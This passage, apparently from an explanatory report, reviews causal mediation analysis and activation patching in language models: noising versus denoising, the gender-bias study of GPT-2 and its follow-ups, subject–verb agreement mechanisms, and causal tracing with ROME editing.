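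Researchers also disagree about which fixed value to use. Zero has no special meaning for most components, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled. Mueller makes an exception for sparse autoencoder features, whose default value is zero. Another option is to learn the constant that harms the network's performance least. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces the average value, so it does not define an NIE or an interaction, and that fixed values can also put the network into unrealistic internal states. To get natural-looking replacement values without a second prompt, some researchers add random noise to the word vectors of the first prompt.

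### Noising and denoising

Papers on activation patching seldom use the words "treatment" and "baseline". They call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest clean, and the altered prompt corrupted. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with one component set to its clean value, to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising runs the clean prompt with one component set to its corrupted value, to see whether the behaviour breaks down. Writing c for the clean prompt and k for the corrupted one, the two measurements are:

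Denoising = Y(k, M(c)) − Y(k)

Noising = Y(c) − Y(c, M(k))

Suppose the corrupted prompt is the baseline, so that a' = k and a = c. Substituting gives

Denoising = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = NIE

Noising = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = TIE

If the clean prompt is the baseline instead, a' = c and a = k, and the match is reversed:

Denoising = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a) = −TIE

Noising = Y(a') − Y(a', M(a)) = −NIE

The minus signs appear because the treatment now removes the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so in the terms used here their denoising measures the NIE and their noising measures the TIE. In the nurse example, the baseline is the nurse sentence. The NIE run is called noising if the experimenter regards that sentence as clean, and denoising if they regard it as corrupted. Readers therefore need to know which prompt is the baseline to tell which effect a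 paper measured by noising or denoising.

The noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the interaction (INT) whichever input is labelled a, because swapping a and a' does not change INT. The two effects are equal only when the interaction is zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how denoising and noising can disagree, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but noising the head removes the behaviour. If the behaviour counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the corrupted prompt is the baseline, the head's NIE is 0 and its TIE is 1. Denoising the neuron fully restores the behaviour, because the neuron's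 clean value already reflects both words.

The pattern reverses when either of two components is enough by itself. Denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising one has no effect because the other still works. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Both results apply only to the chosen pair of prompts and to a network that is otherwise entirely clean or corrupted.

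### How many runs it takes

Each run of the network on a prompt is a forward pass. An experimenter can record the values of all components during the two unmodified passes, so measuring the total effect and the NIE of n components takes n + 2 passes for each pair of prompts. Measuring the NDE as well takes another n passes, or 2n + 2 in all, and the TIE and the interaction then follow by subtraction. For the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, that is 146 passes per pair without the NDE and 290 with it. For 1,000 pairs, the totals are 146,000 and 290,000. For the 9,216 neurons at a single word position, it takes 9,218 passes per pair even without the NDE.

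A patched run can reuse the stored values for all layers before the patch, which saves some computation. The total computation still rises quickly with model size, because larger models have more components and each pass takes longer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with coarse parts, such as the residual stream, and moving to finer ones where the effects are large. Connections between components are even more numerous, and the MIB experiments patched them exactly only in the two smallest of the four main models, using gradient-based estimates for the others.

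## What did the first study, on gender bias in GPT-2, find?

The study behind the nurse example exists in two versions. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues presented at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that a small share of GPT-2's components carries most of the effect of changing a gendered word (sparsity). The longer version also claims that neurons have a much larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest (synergism), and that the direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total effect (decomposability).

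### Prompts and interventions

The main experiments used five sizes of GPT-2, from a distilled model (a small network trained to imitate a larger one) to GPT-2 XL. As a control, the researchers also tested an untrained GPT-2 small with random weights.

The neuron experiments used a set of 2,873 prompts called Professions, which combines 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that" and "The [occupation] cried because", with 169 occupations. The intervention, called set-gender, replaces the occupation with a gendered word that goes against its stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The outcome is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. The mediator is one or more neurons at the position of the occupation.

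To test attention heads, the researchers adapted two existing datasets of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Winobias (160 prompts in the part they mostly used) and Winogender (44 prompts). One Winobias prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The intervention, called swap-gender, changes "she" to "he", and the outcome is again the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. The mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words.

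### How large the total effects were

The table gives the average total effects, as proportions of the baseline ratio.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Professions | Winobias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 | 130.9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 112.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 116.0 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
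| GPT-2 large | 774 | 96.9 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

On Professions, the effects are far smaller with random weights, so the model's response to gendered words must come from training. Vig and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias. The Winobias results mostly support this, but on Professions the smallest model has the second-largest effect.

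The Winobias and Winogender figures come from filtered sets. For each model, the researchers removed the prompts with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one, which raises the average. Without the filter, the Winobias effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12 in GPT-2 small and from 0.12 to 0.01 in the distilled model. The difference between small and large models remains, since GPT-2 XL still has an effect of 0.66.

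Prompts with a very small baseline ratio dominate the Professions average of 112, so it doesn't show that the ratio typically becomes 113 times as large. An unbiased model would also have a nonzero total effect. If a model gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" but had a ratio of 13.1 after "man", its total effect would be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1. The measure therefore combines a stereotype about nurses with the correct knowledge that "man" usually goes with "he", and a component that mediates the effect could be carrying either. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper neither defined bias nor linked it to the treatment effect. There is some evidence that stereotypes do contribute. Across the models, the logarithm of the total effect correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each occupation is.

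The longer version also splits the Professions results by stereotype. For GPT-2 small, it gives an effect of 129.4 for female-stereotyped occupations and 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones, and suggests that society has narrower stereotypes of women's occupations. But these two figures average to 112.3 only if about 85% of the prompts use female-stereotyped occupations, and the paper lists 29 female occupations and 130 male ones. The table's labels may be swapped.

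### Sparsity

When Vig and colleagues patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on Winobias, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger natural indirect effects (NIEs) than the rest. They then patched groups of heads, either taking the k heads with the largest individual effects (top-k) or repeatedly adding the head that most increased the joint effect (greedy). Ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144, and the first six that the greedy method chose were in layers 4 and 5. In the distilled, medium and large models, between 4% and 8% of heads were enough, depending on the set of prompts.

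The three strongest heads also seemed to have different roles. In one WinoBias example, the first attended to the occupation that fitted the stereotype, the second to the words just after it, and the third to the other occupation.

Patching the top 4% of neurons had the same effect as patching all of them. Of these, 57% were in the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or in the first layer. This is partly a result of the study's design. The intervention changes one word, so patching that word's entire embedding exactly reproduces the total effect of changing the word. In later layers, some of the information has moved to other positions, so patching the original position misses it.

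Although a small group matches the effect of the whole, many of the remaining heads and neurons push the ratio in the opposite direction, so the effects partly cancel when all the components are patched. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiments with an algorithm that searches for the set of components with the largest joint effect. Using at most 10% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, they reached an effect of 1,320 on Professions, nearly twelve times the total effect that Vig and colleagues had measured. In every model they tested, about half of the heads or neurons raised the ratio and the other half lowered it.

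The evidence for sparsity is stronger for heads. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on Winobias, the best single head in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.105. The best set they found with 10% of the heads reached only 0.111, and the best with 40% reached 0.120.

### Synergism

For each size of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the neurons' individual NIEs with the effect of patching all the neurons at once. The last column of the table, added for this report, gives the natural logarithm of the factor by which the joint patch multiplies the ratio.

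| Model | Sum of individual NIEs | Joint NIE | ln(1 + joint NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

Vig and colleagues point out that the joint NIE equals the total effect by construction, so their finding is that the individual effects sum to much less than the total. They took this as evidence that neurons amplify one another.

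Much of the gap could come from using the ratio scale. If 1,000 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.00474 whatever the others did, each would have an NIE of 0.00474, and the individual effects would sum to 4.74. Together they would multiply the ratio by about 113, a joint effect of 112. These neurons would look strongly synergistic on the ratio scale, even though their effects on the logarithm of the ratio add up. The measured sums are of the same order as the logarithms in the last column, as they would be if the real neurons behaved roughly like this.

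The comparison is only approximate. The logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms, and the sum counts some effects more than once, because a neuron's value often carries over from one layer to the next. Vig and colleagues saw this in the distilled model, where neurons with the same index in successive layers often had similar effects. But Yan and colleagues' results also fit the explanation, because the effect grew almost exponentially with the number of neurons patched, as it would if the neurons' effects multiplied. In GPT-2 medium it reached 68 million with at most 5% of the neurons. Such large values are possible because the ratio has no upper limit as the probability of one pronoun approaches zero.

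For attention heads, the sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The choice of scale matters less here because the effects are small. For example, a 25% rise in the ratio is 0.25 as a proportion and 0.22 as a logarithm. Vig and colleagues concluded that heads act mostly independently, but Yan and colleagues found pairs of heads in GPT-2 small whose joint effect on Winobias was clearly larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

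### Decomposability

For the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 small, the natural direct effect (NDE) and the NIE added up to nearly the total effect. The interaction was therefore close to zero, which surprised the researchers because the network is so nonlinear. To check this, they compared each head's NIE with its total indirect effect (TIE) on every Winobias prompt, since the two are equal when there is no interaction. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00 but left 22% of the variation unexplained, so the agreement is better on average than for individual prompts. The researchers attribute the small interaction to the similarity of the two prompts, which differ by only one pronoun.

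The decomposition also held approximately when Vig and colleagues patched all the heads at once. In every model except the distilled one, the joint NIE was larger than the joint NDE, so most of the effect passed through the attention weights. Some of the rest may come from the vector for the pronoun itself. For example, "he" might make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations came before it.

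For all the neurons together, the decomposition holds by construction, so it is no evidence about how the network works.

### Other models, other pronouns

Vig and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text one word at a time. Again a few heads accounted for most of the effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. The results were less consistent for BERT and similar models, known as masked models. These have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, so the researchers tried six. The total effect in the large version of BERT ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 depending on the method, and the effect looked concentrated in a few heads under one method but not under another.

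The neuron results did not carry over well to the other models either. None of the five had GPT-2's pattern of a strong effect in the embeddings followed by a rapid drop. Larger versions of the masked models didn't always have larger effects. On Professions, the effect was 29.6 in the base version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, but only 1.8 in the large version.

The main experiments treat gender as binary. To partly address this, the researchers replaced each occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects in the four smaller GPT-2 models were between 7.5 and 12.5, and the strongest neurons were spread across many layers. Vig and colleagues inferred that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. This test is confounded because "they" can also refer to a group of other people, as in "The accountant said that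 they need to pay taxes". All the prompts are in English and follow a few templates. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that verbs in the templates, such as "cried", may carry their own stereotypes, which the experiments do not separate from those of the occupations.

### What debiasing changes inside a model

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used the same measures to study two methods for reducing gender bias in GPT-2 small. One trains the model further on text with gendered words swapped, such as "his" for "her". The other applies extra dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The first method reduced the total effect from 2.87 to 2.05, and the second reduced it to 1.86. The neurons with the largest NIEs were mostly in the embeddings and the first layer, and these neurons also changed the most. The strongest attention heads were in different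 layers in different versions of the model.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The starting value of 2.87 is far below the 112 that Vig and colleagues reported for the same model, although Jeoung and Diesner used only four templates. It is also lower than their separate values for male and female occupations (3.96 and 30.23), so it cannot be an ordinary average of the two.

Jeoung and Diesner also trained the model to detect toxic comments, after which the total effect was only 0.12. They concluded that this training reduced the model's gender bias. However, Vig and colleagues found the same effect in a model with random weights. A model trained to label comments may have lost much of its ability to predict pronouns, and the total effect can't distinguish this from a reduction in bias. Other measures gave mixed results on whether the debiasing methods worked. Training on exchanged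 words lowered GPT-2's preference for stereotypical sentences on one benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, from 56.9% to 55.0%, but it worsened the bias on several tests of how closely the model associates male and female names with careers, family, science and the arts.

### Fine-tuning only the identified heads

If mediation analysis finds the components responsible for a bias, changing only those components should reduce the bias with less damage to the rest of the model. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023). They selected the ten heads with the largest NIEs on an expanded Professions set, and also selected heads with two other search methods. Five heads appeared in all three selections.

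Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads in the middle of the same model. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the prompts. In Professions, a head has to move gender information from the occupation to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts a pronoun. In Winobias, the prompt already contains the pronoun, and the model has to identify whom it refers to. The two studies also differed in what they patched, since Vig and colleagues replaced only the attention weights.

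Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the percentage improvement on three measures of bias and the percentage increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. DiffMask+, their own search method, learns which heads to select.

| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Increase in perplexity |
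|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 17.0 |
| Ten heads with the largest NIEs | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 16.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 17.5 |

Fine-tuning the selected heads worked clearly better than fine-tuning random heads on CrowS-Pairs, but slightly worse on WinoBias, where fine-tuning the whole model or the last four attention layers worked best. Fine-tuning ten heads harmed the model's general ability much less than fine-tuning the whole model, but the harm was about the same whether the ten heads were selected or random. The smaller harm therefore seems to come from changing fewer parameters rather than from the choice of heads.

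### Newer models

Later studies disagree on where gender bias is located. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that the heads in Llama-7B whose removal mattered most were spread across all the layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews several other studies, most of which place biased heads and neurons near the end of the network, although some models also have biased neurons in the early layers. These studies used different prompts, interventions and measures of bias, so differences between the models may not explain the disagreement.

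The strength of the effect also varies between models of similar size. Yan and colleagues tested two recent small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on WinoBias. When they patched 10% of the heads, the largest effect they found was 0.75 in the Llama model and 0.09 in the Qwen model.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied a task closer to practical use. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, to write short descriptions of patients with particular diseases. The model made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients female, although women are about 64% of sarcoidosis patients in the United States. The researchers took the output of the layer-18 MLP for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the last token of the disease's name. The patient's gender changed only when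 they doubled the inserted values, which made every patient male. The layer can therefore control the patient's gender, but the model did not produce the doubled values for either prompt, so the result is not a natural indirect effect.

The same kind of patch worked outside medicine. Ahsan and colleagues took the values for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer, multiplied them by five, and inserted them into prompts from Professions that the model had completed with female pronouns. This changed the gender in 25 of 26 cases. Race was harder to change. Patches in an early layer and several middle layers had some effect, and patching neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one, which suggests the model spreads information about race over more of the network.

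## What did mediation analysis show about subject–verb agreement?

"The key to the cabinets" takes the verb "is", because the subject is "key". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "are". Linguists call a misleading noun like "cabinets" an attractor. These sentences have a right answer, unlike the gender-bias prompts, where an unbiased model has no reason to favour "he" or "she" after "The nurse said that". A competent model should strongly favour "is" when the subject is "key" and "are" when it is "keys", so a large total effect from changing the subject is a sign of competence.

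Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method of Vig and colleagues to agreement. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet, on six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. (In the same year, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, studied agreement by altering a whole grammatical concept inside a model instead of single neurons.)

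| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | Nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Nothing |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | An adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Two adverbs |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | A phrase with a noun |
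| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | A clause with a noun |

### How strongly the models preferred the right verb

The intervention, called swap-number, makes a singular subject plural or a plural one singular. The outcome is the probability of the verb form that was originally wrong divided by that of the form that was originally right. As in the gender-bias study, effects are proportions of the baseline outcome. If G is the probability of the correct form divided by that of the incorrect form, the total effect for a pair of sentences is

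TE = G(singular subject) × G(plural subject) − 1

The total effect is therefore the same whichever sentence is the baseline. A general preference for plural verbs also cancels out, because it raises one G by the same factor as it lowers the other.

When the subject and verb were adjacent, the average total effect in GPT-2 was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. For a single pair of sentences with equal margins, this would mean favouring the correct verb form by between 32 to 1 and 71 to 1 in each sentence. Adverbs raised the total effect because they increased the probability of the correct form more than that of the incorrect one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Phrases and clauses containing a noun lowered the effect. Distance alone can't explain this difference, since the adverbs in "openly and deliberately" separate the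 subject and verb by as many words as "behind the cars" does.

Larger models did not consistently have larger total effects. Models of all sizes had effects near zero when their weights were random. In GPT-2 medium, the margin was always larger for plural subjects than for singular ones, even after a singular attractor.

### Two profiles across the layers

To locate the effect, Finlayson and colleagues measured the natural indirect effect (NIE) of each neuron and averaged the highest 5% in each layer. In GPT-2, the result depended on whether anything separated the subject from the verb. With nothing between them, the NIEs kept rising towards the top layers. With even one adverb between them, the NIEs peaked at the word embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL had the same two profiles, while XLNet had only one, which resembled GPT-2's profile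 for separated sentences. In a GPT-2 model with random weights, the NIEs were tiny at the embeddings and close to zero above them, so the profiles come from training.

The researchers also checked whether the same neurons mattered in different sentence structures. They scored how similar the structures were, using features such as the number of words between subject and verb, and compared these scores with the overlap between the structures' top neurons. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, similar structures tended to share more neurons. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers displayed the layer that matched best and had adjusted one feature's weight to make the similarity scores more intuitive.

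The results for attention heads were unclear. In GPT-2 small, positive and negative NIEs mostly cancelled, and Finlayson and colleagues thought these effects might be noise. Attention is the only way to move information between word positions, so some heads must carry the subject's number to the verb when other words come between them. The experiment may have missed these heads because of its choice of mediator. Vig and colleagues patched only a head's attention weights. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they could not have detected a head that attends equally to "key" and "keys" but copies different information from each.

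### Do two profiles mean two mechanisms?

Finlayson and colleagues write in their results that the two profiles "may indicate" distinct mechanisms for short and long distances. In their abstract, they report "two distinct mechanisms" without that qualification. The neurons with large effects are in different layers in the two kinds of sentence, but a single mechanism could also produce this pattern.

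The alternative depends on which word's neurons the researchers patched. The paper does not specify this, but Vig and colleagues always patched neurons at the word that the intervention changes, which here is the subject. A left-to-right model predicts the next word from the top-layer vector at the last position. After "The athlete", the last position is the subject, so neurons there can affect the prediction in every layer. After "The kids gently", the model predicts from the vector for "gently". Patching the top-layer vector for "kids" has no effect, because no attention layer remains to carry the change to "gently". In lower layers, a patch at "kids" has no effect if attention has already copied the subject's number to "gently".

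A network could therefore use the same mechanism in both adjacent and separated sentences. It would store the subject's number, move it if necessary, and raise the score of the matching verb. If we measured this mechanism only at the subject, its effect would last to the top layer in adjacent sentences and disappear in separated ones. Measuring only at the subject could also explain some of the differences in the top neurons, because the neurons that raise the verb's score would be at another position in separated sentences. Patching the last position as well would help distinguish one mechanism from two.

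XLNet may fit this account too. Finlayson and colleagues conjecture that XLNet has a single profile because it trains on many word orders. But XLNet normally makes its prediction at an extra position that stands for the missing word, so the effect at the subject should fall to zero in the top layer for every structure, as it did. XLNet's top neurons also overlapped less between structures than those of the other models, which is hard to reconcile with the single shared mechanism that its layer profile might suggest.

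### Five languages

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) repeated the neuron experiments in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested two multilingual models, XGLM (which generates text from left to right) and multilingual BERT (a masked model), plus a separate BERT-type model for each language. They used up to 200 sentences for each structure and could use only nouns and verbs that form a single token.

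Mueller, Xia and Linzen found two profiles in every language and both types of model. This is a problem for the explanation based on position. A masked model always predicts at a separate position, so that explanation gives no reason for adjacent sentences to differ from the rest. They conclude that they cannot tell from their findings whether there are two mechanisms or a single one whose output the model uses differently depending on the preceding words.

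They ruled out a simpler explanation, that the neurons for adjacent agreement just track common word pairs. They ran the same analysis on pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and on plausible combinations such as "red apple". In English, the 30 neurons with the largest NIEs for these pairs were almost entirely different from the top 30 for agreement. The agreement structures shared many more neurons with one another than expected by chance, since two random sets of 30 neurons from multilingual BERT have only an 8.6% chance of sharing any.

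Sharing between languages was weaker. In XGLM, the overlap was above chance for all structures, but most of the top neurons were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was above chance only for some of the structures in which other words separate the subject from the verb.

The researchers also patched growing groups of neurons, starting with the strongest. The table gives the results for simple agreement in English.

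| Model | Neurons needed to match the total effect | Neurons at the largest joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| XGLM | 4.5% | 16.5% |

For the two BERT models, 1.0% was the smallest group tested. Multilingual BERT's total effect was also easy to reach because it was often close to zero, but the model's largest joint effect for simple agreement was about 340. Mueller, Xia and Linzen infer that tests of a model's output underestimate its sensitivity to grammar, because many weaker neurons have the opposite effect. But the outcome is a ratio with no upper limit, and the search selects neurons that raise it, so the 340 may partly reflect that selection.

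### Finding the missing heads

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched the outputs of heads instead of their attention weights, which revealed the kind of head that the 2021 study had missed. They studied Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. Patching the residual stream at the subject in early layers strongly affected the predicted verb. At layer 13, attention moved information from the subject to the last position, as the position-based explanation assumes.

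One head in that layer accounted for most of this effect. It wrote whether the subject was singular or plural along a single direction, and neurons in later blocks used that information. The most influential neuron promoted plural verb forms when its value was positive and singular forms when it was negative. The same head also mattered in Spanish, where adding the direction found in English to the head's output changed verbs from singular to plural. Two other Gemma models each had a similar head.

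An intervention that switches the verb between singular and plural may work through a path the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses agreement as one of two benchmark tasks for detecting interventions that produce the expected answer in this way.

### One circuit for several structures

The most direct evidence on the number of mechanisms comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026). They studied pythia-1b, an open model with saved copies from different points in its training. They used sentences with a prepositional phrase to assemble a circuit of ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the last position. Earlier agreement circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had up to about 250 parts.

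They then tested the circuit's sufficiency and necessity on other structures. Sufficiency is the circuit's NIE as a share of the total effect, measured on the logit difference. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the circuit's values are replaced by their averages.

| Sentence type | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
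| Subject relative clause ("that liked the doctor") | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause ("that the doctor liked") | 76% | 80% |
| Subject and verb adjacent | 67% | 78% |
| Prepositional phrase, then an adverb | not given | 42% |

The circuit carries most of the effect even when the subject and verb are adjacent, so this model uses much of the same mechanism whether or not a prepositional phrase separates them. The overlap is incomplete, though, because values taken from sentences with a prepositional phrase worked well in sentences without one (85% sufficiency), but the reverse transfer reached only 59%.

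Adding an adverb caused a much larger drop. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last position may work only directly after a noun phrase. This result divides the sentences differently from the 2021 profiles, which grouped adverbs with prepositional phrases and separated both from adjacent sentences. It comes from one model and a partly hand-picked circuit, with only 32 sentence pairs for the adjacent case. Still, the experiment tests whether the same components work in both kinds of sentence, which a layer profile cannot do.

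The circuit also changed during training while the behaviour stayed fairly stable. Pythia-1b got 99.0% of sentence pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end. The leading attention head was in layer 15 at the first point and layer 13 at the second, and the number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures fell from an estimated 555 to 31. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the three leading heads were never the same at both points. A mechanism found in one trained model may therefore differ from the one used by another model, or by the same model earlier in training.

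### Sharing across languages and kinds of agreement

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched attention heads in models from five families and compared 29 languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar heads, and languages without these changes, such as Chinese, were less similar to them. English was in between, but closer to the first group in the third-person singular, where its verbs take an ending. These results suggest more sharing across languages than the neuron overlaps of 2022 did, but the two studies measured different components. The 2026 prompts were also explicit conjugation exercises, so the results may not carry over to ordinary sentences.

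Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared agreement with other parts of English grammar in seven models. They selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Different tests of subject–verb agreement shared about 40% of these units on average. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb agreement and the match between "these" and a plural noun, also shared more units with one another than with unrelated rules.

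Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models. These figures measure ablation effects rather than indirect effects.

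## How did the indirect effect become activation patching and causal tracing?

Vig and colleagues measured total, direct and indirect effects for each component. Most later studies kept only the natural indirect effect (NIE) and ranked components by its average over many prompts, usually called the average indirect effect (AIE). One of the best-known uses of the AIE is causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model recalls a fact.

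### Causal tracing, run by run

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". The mediator is a hidden state, meaning the residual stream at one word position after one layer. Tracing a fact takes three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the prompt. Record the probability of "Seattle" and store every hidden state.
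2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the word vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. Record the probability of "Seattle" again.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but put back the clean hidden state at one position and layer. Let the later layers compute normally and record the probability. Do this for every position and layer in turn.

The effects are then

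TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

With the corrupted run as the baseline and the clean run as the treatment, IE is the NIE. The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the word vectors, because at a third of that strength the total effects were too small to divide up. (Many later studies replace the subject with another word instead.)

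Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the largest average indirect effects.

| What was restored | Word position | Layer | AIE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten layers of MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | around 17 | 6.6 |
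| Ten layers of attention outputs | Last token of the subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten layers of attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | around 32 | about 8 |

Large effects near the end of the prompt were expected because the model makes its prediction there, but the effects in the middle layers at the end of the subject were new. The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time, since restoring a single output did almost nothing. Some prompts also differed from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows", not "Player".

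### Separating the MLPs from attention

A restored state at the subject can affect the answer because later MLPs at the same position process it further or because attention copies it to the end of the prompt. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Any remaining effect must bypass those MLPs, which makes it a path-specific effect. Path patching later generalised the idea.

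Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect of states in higher layers. Freezing attention outputs produced no such change. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

They tested this with an editing method called ROME. It treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a lookup table that maps a vector for the subject to a vector for what the model should recall about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a recall vector that produces the answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the subject's vector retrieves the new one, disturbing other entries as little as possible. On one benchmark, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited statements.

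### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They compared this with how far a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

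At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages are partly a ceiling effect, because average edit success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result was similar where edit success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four more editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and three more editing methods. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial problem designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give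 the true answer despite noise on the subject.

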